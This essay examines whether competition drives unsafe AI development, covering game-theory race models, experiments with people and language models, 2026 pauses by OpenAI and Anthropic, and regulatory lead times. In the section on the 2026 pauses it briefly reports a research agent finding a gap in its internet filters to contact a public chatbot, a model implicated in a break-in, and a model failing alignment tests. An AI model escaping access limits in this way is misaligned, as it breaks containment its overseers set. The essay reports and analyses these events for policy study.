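| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 1.08 | 1.35 |

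A safe company does well against an unsafe rival because it gets the whole market whenever customers abandon the rival, so safe behaviour spreads. But two unsafe companies would earn 1.35 each, while two safe ones earn only 1. Han and colleagues conclude that in conditions like these, regulators should encourage companies to take more risk, for example by monitoring them less.

The advice differs between short and long races because companies gain different things by skipping precautions. In the short race, an unsafe company mostly gains by taking the prize from its rival, while in the long race it mostly gains by saving the money it would have spent on precautions. If both companies save that money and setbacks are rare, both can end up better off.

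This conclusion depends on three assumptions. One is that safety is expensive. When two companies are both safe, each spends 2c/b of its revenue on precautions, which is 50% with the published values. If customers never discover which companies skip precautions, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones whenever the risk of a setback is below that share. If precautions took only 5% of revenue, companies would gain by skipping them only at risks below 5%.

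Han and colleagues also measure social welfare by the racers' average payoff. In one version they test, a setback spreads, but only to other racers. In the example, two unsafe companies together earn 0.7 more per round than two safe ones and expect 0.2 setbacks between them. That advantage would disappear if each setback also cost the public more than 3.5 for every round of the race. The whole market is worth 4 per round, so the harm to the public would not have to be enormous.

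Finally, the total risk of a setback is the same however long the race lasts. If an unsafe company instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a setback in each round, its total risk would be about 6.5% over the 67 rounds it takes to finish the short race, and a setback would be practically certain in the long race.

### What this means for someone who thinks AGI is distant

A person who thinks AGI is distant seems to be saying that W is large. If so, the prize should not tempt anyone to cut corners today, and the second premise of the argument for regulation is much weaker. Under some conditions, it even becomes an argument for less regulation. The model supports some of the three good replies better than others.

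#### A distant finish can still make a short race

The model's results depend on how the prize per round compares with the benefit from sales. With the published values, the two are equal in a race of 2,500 rounds. Han and colleagues don't specify how long a round lasts. If it lasts a week, 2,500 rounds take 48 years and their long race takes about 19,000 years. If it lasts a day, 2,500 rounds take about seven years and the long race takes about 2,700 years.

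These values are illustrative, so the figures are not evidence about real companies. But the model implies that if the prize for building AGI is large enough, a company that expects it in 2050 may have as much reason to hurry as one that expects a smaller prize in 2028.

#### Companies act on the date they expect

A sceptic may think AGI is forty years away, but a company that expects it in three will behave as if it is in a short race. The model only partly supports this argument, because its players all know the real length of the race and respond to that. Han and colleagues acknowledge that talk about how close AGI is might strongly influence a race, but they leave that question to later work.

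Rules would not necessarily help even if companies are mistaken about the length of the race. Suppose they believe it has 100 rounds when it has a million, and customers never discover who is cutting corners. The companies will cut corners at any risk below 78%. But given the real length, cutting corners makes them worse off only when the risk is above 50%. At a risk of 40%, a regulator in the model has no reason to correct their mistake. Someone who wants rules at that level of risk has to argue that safety precautions burden companies less than Han and colleagues assumed, or that setbacks harm the public. Both are plausible, but the published model does not include either.

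#### Other prizes are closer than AGI

Companies and armies also compete for goals unrelated to AGI, such as the leading position in coding tools or a temporary advantage in drones. A prize of only 1,000 is still worth 100 per round if a company can win it in ten rounds. The model applies well to these races because Han and colleagues designed it for supremacy in any one field. They acknowledge that treating AGI as a single race is a limitation, since developers will probably have to solve several problems on different time scales.

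The reply works only if there is a real prize for coming first. Many markets have room for several successful companies for decades, with no point at which one of them wins, and there the analysis of the long race is the better guide. A sceptic about AGI who relies on this reply therefore needs evidence that some prize nearer than AGI goes mostly to whoever comes first.

### How people and language models play the game

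In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 people online and paired them, with each person running a company in a technology race. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Players also earned points in each round:

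| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

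Even at the 90% maximum, one unsafe move is very tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move and the other doesn't respond, the first takes the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it, and averages about 99 points. If the other responds, the first is no longer ahead and both have taken on risk.

Excluding the first round, players chose unsafe development in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not playing as their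 model predicted.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. A player who had just played safe and was about level in the race had roughly 1.9 times the odds of playing unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. With that type of analysis, the figure was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

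The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to play unsafe next. This result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, though this was also not significant at the usual 5% level. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but establishing that would take a new experiment designed to test it.

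Every player had a rival, so without a comparison group of people developing the technology alone, the experiment also can't show how much competition contributed. The prize was worth about 11 points per round on average, several times what a player could earn from a round. This made it a short race in Han and colleagues' sense, so the experiment provides no evidence about how people behave in a long race. The stakes were also tiny, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

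In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Most of the models also tended to play much the same way every time, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano varied more. The researchers sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. People's games fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

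These results are weak evidence of how AI would act in a real race. In a separate check, an older, smaller model remembered the rules 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Models that choose moves without keeping track of the race aren't really making strategic decisions. Pham and colleagues did not publish this check for the seven models in their main comparison.

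### When racers hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with the highest level of enmity considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In two recent models, a disaster can be far worse than losing, even to a bitter enemy, and the two give opposite results.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two countries that could build superintelligence. Each can race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both countries. A country that pauses is slower but has no chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be much greater than 1.

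Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and a small lead in capability counts for a lot. The paper's formulas then give three possibilities:

| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

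The two thresholds fall if capability is a less reliable guide to who will win. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that confidence encourages racing. If they are right, people who doubt that AGI is close could make restraint easier by spreading their doubts.

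When one country is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. The leader has little to gain from extra speed, but the country behind may have no other way to win.

All this depends on the assumption that a catastrophe can cost more than winning is worth. It also depends on a generous idea of a pause. If both countries pause in the model, one of them still wins, and does so safely. A moratorium that kept superintelligence from both countries for decades would be less attractive. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. That is fair evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts the cost of a catastrophe above 1.6 times the value of victory. (Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on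 developing superintelligence until it is safe.)

Tan (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025. Suppose that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe whoever deploys AGI first, and that each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Each side's expected loss from catastrophe is then 150, whether it comes first or second. The only difference is the prize, so each side still wants to be first. If each side would lose a million instead, the expected loss would be 150,000 for both, and each would still want to be first.

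Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It produces a "suicide region", the conditions under which both sides deploy even though they expect to be worse off as a result. The region grows as the potential catastrophe becomes more harmful, because the race gets worse for everyone but each side still has just as much reason to try to win. Tan therefore doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten the racers into stopping. He proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, so that only that side would pay, and sharing the prize, so that coming second would matter less.

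Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, that the race has already begun, and that a rival will deploy if you don't. The third assumption explains most of the disagreement with Roussel and colleagues. In their model, a country that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe, so its restraint reduces the danger to everyone. In Tan's model, waiting only changes who causes the catastrophe. Choosing between the models for a real race requires knowing how much one racer's caution lowers the total risk.

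Economists who model companies rather than countries also find that racing depends on circumstances. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing laboratories with three that follow a common limit on research. In the model, the competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

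Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then adjusted how strongly the laboratories respond to competition until the model reproduced that speed, so neither figure is a finding. The more useful result is that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information usually makes a race more dangerous, but their teams learn only who is ahead, which doesn't help them catch up. Gan's laboratories share the discoveries themselves. Gan also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to restrain themselves when they can hide their capabilities. In that model, the firms don't race if the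 risk of disaster is high, but they race indefinitely if it is low.

The number of firms in a race also affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that an industry has a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety. As more firms share the pool, they spend more of it on speed. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are few of them, but above a certain number they race even though they would expect to lose by achieving it, much as in Tan's suicide region.

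Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, changed who competes with whom in the model with short and long races. In the original, every company is equally likely to compete with every other. When they gave a few companies many competitors and most companies only a few, unsafe behaviour became much less common in both kinds of race. Giving every company the same small number of competitors made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the unequal number of competitors. Their result relies on companies imitating successful competitors, which lets a few well-connected ones influence the rest. Regulators might then be able to change a whole industry by concentrating on those few.

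Tan also compares his results with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which both sides can hold back if the expected harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins and his are already in it. If both models are right, countries will find it easier to agree on restraint before they commit to a race. Neither model predicts when that commitment will happen, and it could be long before AGI arrives.

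## How AI developers and governments have in fact behaved under competition

Game theorists can work out when competitors have a reason to cut corners, but only the competitors' conduct shows whether they do. Four kinds of conduct would support the premise that competition weakens safety: companies shortening their safety tests, weakening their commitments or releasing models early, and officials refusing to make rules. Each can have an innocent explanation, such as a company shortening a test because it has found a quicker way to run it. The evidence is strongest when the people who made a decision gave a rival as their reason.

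### Signs of a harmful race

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models for dangerous abilities from several months to a few days. The newspaper's sources, people familiar with the tests, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI attributed it to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't know what longer tests would have found.

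The evidence about commitments is better, because it comes from a company's own policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. But it also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than that rival. These conditions limit how far standards could fall, and the permission doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed any safeguard. Still, the policy makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on how a less careful competitor behaves.

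The evidence that companies release models too early is weaker. In late 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo, telling staff to improve ChatGPT even if this delayed projects such as advertising and a personal assistant. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, he was reportedly setting aside AGI, once the company's top priority, to keep up with competitors. This is an example of a company competing for a goal nearer than AGI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released anything before it was safe.

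In the clearest case, a government official publicly gave competition as his reason for rejecting a pause. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. However, a pause is far more drastic than most safety rules.

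In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They know their employers better than outsiders do, but the statement gives no example of a skipped test or a rushed model. So there is good evidence that the pressure exists, but much less that it has made any particular model more dangerous.

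### The pauses of 2026

Competition leaves companies some room for caution, because two of the leaders held back work several times in 2026.

| Company | When | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in and the hacking ability of its new model, Astra |
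| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment |

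(Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks.)

The August pause was expensive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI announced the pause only days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore risked falling behind a rival that had not paused. By late September, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*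 (2026).

The incident behind OpenAI's September pause was less serious than the Hugging Face break-in. An agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The company still stopped training, and decided to start a new run rather than resume the old one. ChatGPT stayed online throughout, 北京商报 reported, so the pause did not cut off OpenAI's income. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirmed that the pause was over.

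OpenAI probably lost more sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers were about to get the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long.

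Both companies also gave outsiders more access. Without waiting for competitors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access that employees have (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The limits on what evaluators can publish matter, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

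### What restraint by one company can show

Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial". In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters think the delay changes much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in their forecasting model, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is holding back one training run while the rest of its research continues. If the forecasters are right, Anthropic also loses almost none of its lead. The delay could still be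 worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the AI model harder to steal or better behaved.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written about what companies could do with "an extra year or two", which is longer than either of these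 delays.

The two estimates agree partly because they use the same model, which assumes AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically. Someone who doubts this has less reason to trust the exact figures. But the delays are short mainly because research continues in the meantime, and that reason doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI.

The pauses disprove the claim that no company can slow down at all under competition. They don't show what a company would do if caution delayed it by six months while a rival was about to release something better. They also don't reveal motives, because caution can be good for business. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. In September Altman discussed a joint pause with rival laboratories while OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had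 stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The shortage doesn't make the safety reasons false, but a company gives up less by slowing its research when it needs the computing power elsewhere.

Some critics doubt that the companies want to slow down. When Anthropic called for an international mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against his view, but the forecasters' estimate makes it weak. Curi and colleagues reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned of technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying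 lobbyists to do the opposite. Lobbying records would therefore be a useful check on what the companies say about pacing.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, accepts that the pauses are a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies should use the time to build serious preventive controls. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

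### Winning, guardrails and chips

At the United Nations in September, President Trump said that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). In early November he was more accommodating, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

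These remarks are more consistent than they seem if the condition about China matters most. On that reading, the government will accept safety rules as long as they don't threaten the American lead. How well Americans are protected then depends on how close China is to catching up, much as OpenAI's policy ties its safeguards to those of its rivals.

The White House has also cooperated on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praised it for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and noted that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to Anthropic's access for evaluators. Both actions suggest that the government was not thinking only of winning.

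The US administration's strictest rules on AI apply to chips. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used such data centres abroad to get around earlier controls. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The administration is evidently willing to regulate AI when the rules slow down a rival.

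Much less is known about what China wants. Bessent said that China would not pause, but a country can refuse to pause without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China's aims could change, or its government could be hiding them. The strength of Chinese models doesn't show that the state is racing, since it could reflect the ambitions of companies instead. If the paper is right, the United States may be about to provoke a race that it believes has already begun.

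### How talk of imminent AGI can feed a race

The belief that AGI is near can make countries compete even if it is false. Officials in one country hear that AGI will arrive soon and that whoever builds it could dominate the world. They conclude that they can't risk coming second, so they spend more and resist rules that might slow them down. Rival countries see this, draw the same conclusion and do the same, which appears to confirm the first country's fears.

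Some evidence supports the early steps. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues cite this as an example of the growing belief in the United States that a race is already under way. There is less evidence for the last step because little is known about China's aims.

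The same belief could make war more likely. States have sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think one protection against this is that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That protection would disappear if officials became convinced a rival was months away from building it.

A person who thinks AGI is distant has an extra reason to object to such a race. Suppose, for illustration, that a government drops a safety rule to bring AGI three months closer, and that this adds a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. If AGI is two years away, the added risk before it arrives is about 2%, in exchange for a three-month lead when a lead matters most. If AGI is thirty years away, the added risk is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30), and the three months will probably make no difference. The sceptic thinks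 the government is accepting the larger risk because it wrongly expects AGI soon.

Sinha argues that words like "superintelligence" misdirect public concern and derail law, and that both panic about rogue minds and utopian promises depend on treating software as if it were a person. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this argument, because the models' actions were a security problem however people described them. His argument is stronger when applied to Trump's speech, which described a contest but didn't explain what winning it would involve.

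However, talk of imminent AGI also leads people to ask for restraint. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* because they thought their companies could be close to automating AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares their sense of urgency. According to Curi and colleagues, he wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but he supports slowing down now because the models are stronger.

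A belief that AGI is near doesn't have to make anyone race. The belief that the first to build it will win everything seems more dangerous, though people often hold both beliefs. Pachocki and Bessent spoke within days of each other and both thought the stakes were enormous, but only Bessent treated coming second as the worst possible outcome.

### Whether competition can make AI safer

Amodei argues in his second essay that competition can also reward safety. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published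 on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI defended competition on other grounds, writing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

Embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI within about a month, which fits Amodei's account. It isn't a clean test of that account, because the White House was also encouraging the practice and the break-in had given OpenAI its own reasons to adopt it.

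Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, argues in reply to Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying near the front, Anthropic pushes its competitors towards better safety practices but also towards superintelligence. Amodei admits this tension. Mowshowitz believes that even Anthropic's practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei also weakens the case for staying in front by conceding that a company can set an example without being in the lead, although he thinks the example works less well. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise a safety practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

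Competition rewards only the kinds of safety that customers can see. A programmer notices when a coding tool deletes the wrong file, and may switch to another product. But the programmer will probably never find out whether the tool would help a stranger attack a hospital, and wouldn't suffer the harm if it did. Markets are therefore likely to make AI more reliable for the people who pay for it, but to do much less about dangers to everyone else.

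### Whether slowing down lets a worse rival win

The most common objection to slowing down is that a less careful competitor will take the lead. If a company that spends heavily on safety stops for a year and a reckless one doesn't, the most powerful AI may end up less safe than if neither had stopped. Amodei makes this argument about countries, and thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

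One reply is that the rival would slow down too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American ones released weaker models. Many train their own systems on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and some could steal the models. How much Chinese companies would slow down depends on how much they rely on copying. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the two people are right, China would continue to catch up, but more slowly.

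Amodei's second reply to his own worry, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can protect that lead in other ways, such as controls on chips. A lead of 6 to 12 months leaves time for precautions that take weeks or months, but not for several years of caution.

Lifland thinks safety requires several years, because nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. He therefore accepts part of the objection and concludes that the United States must seek an agreement with China. He would first pause AI research, to gain time and to show China that the offer was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as needed to avoid losing. But a pause that China didn't match would use up some of the lead that this fallback depends on.

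People who think AGI is distant can answer more simply that a rival that gains a six-month lead in 2027 won't have a permanent advantage, and that there will be many chances to overtake it. But this answer doesn't apply to capabilities that arrive before AGI. A six-month lead in finding software flaws could be enough to break into another country's power grid.

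## Why rules can be urgent when the worst danger is distant

Someone who expects AGI in 2070 may still want new laws next year because AI is already doing harm, competition may become harder to restrain, and rules take years to make. People often give these reasons together, but each supports different laws.

### What each reason supports

Harm that is already happening calls for rules against it. In 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, about a year after the European Commission proposed the amending law that contains it, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. People could support the ban without holding any view about AGI, but it does nothing about dangers that have not yet appeared.

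A company that slows down alone achieves little, so competition is a reason for rules that bind every competitor. Such rules are urgent only if restraint gets harder with time. That seems likely where companies take on investors and customers who expect speed, and Tan's comparison of race models suggests that countries can agree more easily before they commit themselves. But a frightening incident can make restraint easier, as the Hugging Face break-in did at OpenAI. If such incidents are common, a government that waits might get stronger rules, so competition is a less certain reason to hurry than present harm.

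Some safeguards, such as a profession of trained AI auditors, take a long time to build, which is a reason to start on them now. This doesn't require restricting anyone today. The argument also doesn't apply to a danger that could not arrive until long after a rule against it was ready.

### Counting back from the danger

The lead-time argument comes down to a subtraction:

latest safe start = date of the danger − years needed to make the rule and bring it into force

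The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, gives a real figure for the second number. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and Cooley gives the later dates:

| Step | Date | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Bans on the most harmful uses apply | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4.3 |
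| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 |

Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Even excluding those systems, a law proposed in December 2026 that took as long as the period in the last row would not apply in full until March 2034. For such a law to apply in full today, the Commission would have had to propose it in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

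Writing and passing the Act took less than half of the 7.3 years. Much of the rest has been spent building what the law needs to work. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have standards and guidelines before the requirements applied.

The United States may face the same problem. In comments on proposed federal legislation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the proposal relies on evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Developing them will take years. Congress could override state AI laws much sooner, which would remove the state protections before the federal ones were ready.

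Some rules take far less time. Two members of Congress took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee the most advanced AI, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, but an introduced bill must still pass to become law. California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one, S.B. 53, a year later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the more modest state bills, which mirror what companies already do, have become law while the most demanding ones have failed.

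The lead time for a rule depends on what it requires. It is probably longest for rules that need new standards, new inspectors or the agreement of other countries. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no agreement existed four months before that deadline.

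### Why the median is the wrong date to plan from

The subtraction requires a date for the danger, which nobody knows. Using the median forecast leaves an even chance that AGI will arrive before the rule does. Ben, the imaginary forecaster, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2100. If the probability between those years is spread evenly, his median is about 2073, and with a lead time of 7.3 years he would start work on a rule in 2065. To cut the chance of being late to 10%, he would have to count back from the end of 2035 and start by September 2028.

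How much lateness is acceptable depends on what the rule costs. Let:

- q be the chance that the danger arrives in a given year
- H be the harm the rule would then prevent
- c be the cost of having the rule for a year

Delaying a rule by a year is a mistake if the rule would cost less that year than the average loss from going without it. That loss is the chance of a catastrophe that year multiplied by the damage the rule would prevent, so the calculation doesn't use the median date for AGI. Ben's yearly chance of AGI up to 2035 is about 1.1%, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI would end in catastrophe, which makes the yearly chance of catastrophe about 0.22%. A rule that would prevent $10 trillion of damage is therefore worth having at any cost below about $22 billion a year. If the rule has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the limit falls to $2.2 billion.

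Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the value of q. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, unlike the figures insurers use to set prices. That is a fair reason to distrust the $22 billion estimate, but not to wait, because a government that waits is also betting that q is small. Uncertainty about q is a reason to choose measures that are cheap, or that would be useful whether q is large or small.

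The calculation also assumes that a rule written later would be no better than one written now. People who want to wait usually argue that it would be better.

### The case for waiting

Rules made early may fit badly. The Commission drafted the AI Act before chatbots became popular, and the EU had to rework it in a hurry to cover them. The American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s were a worse mistake. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the government feared that criminals would hide their messages, so it limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

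Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends half. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for licensing of the most powerful models in 2023. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but a licence would have been easier for it to obtain than for a new competitor. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers, as the American state laws do.

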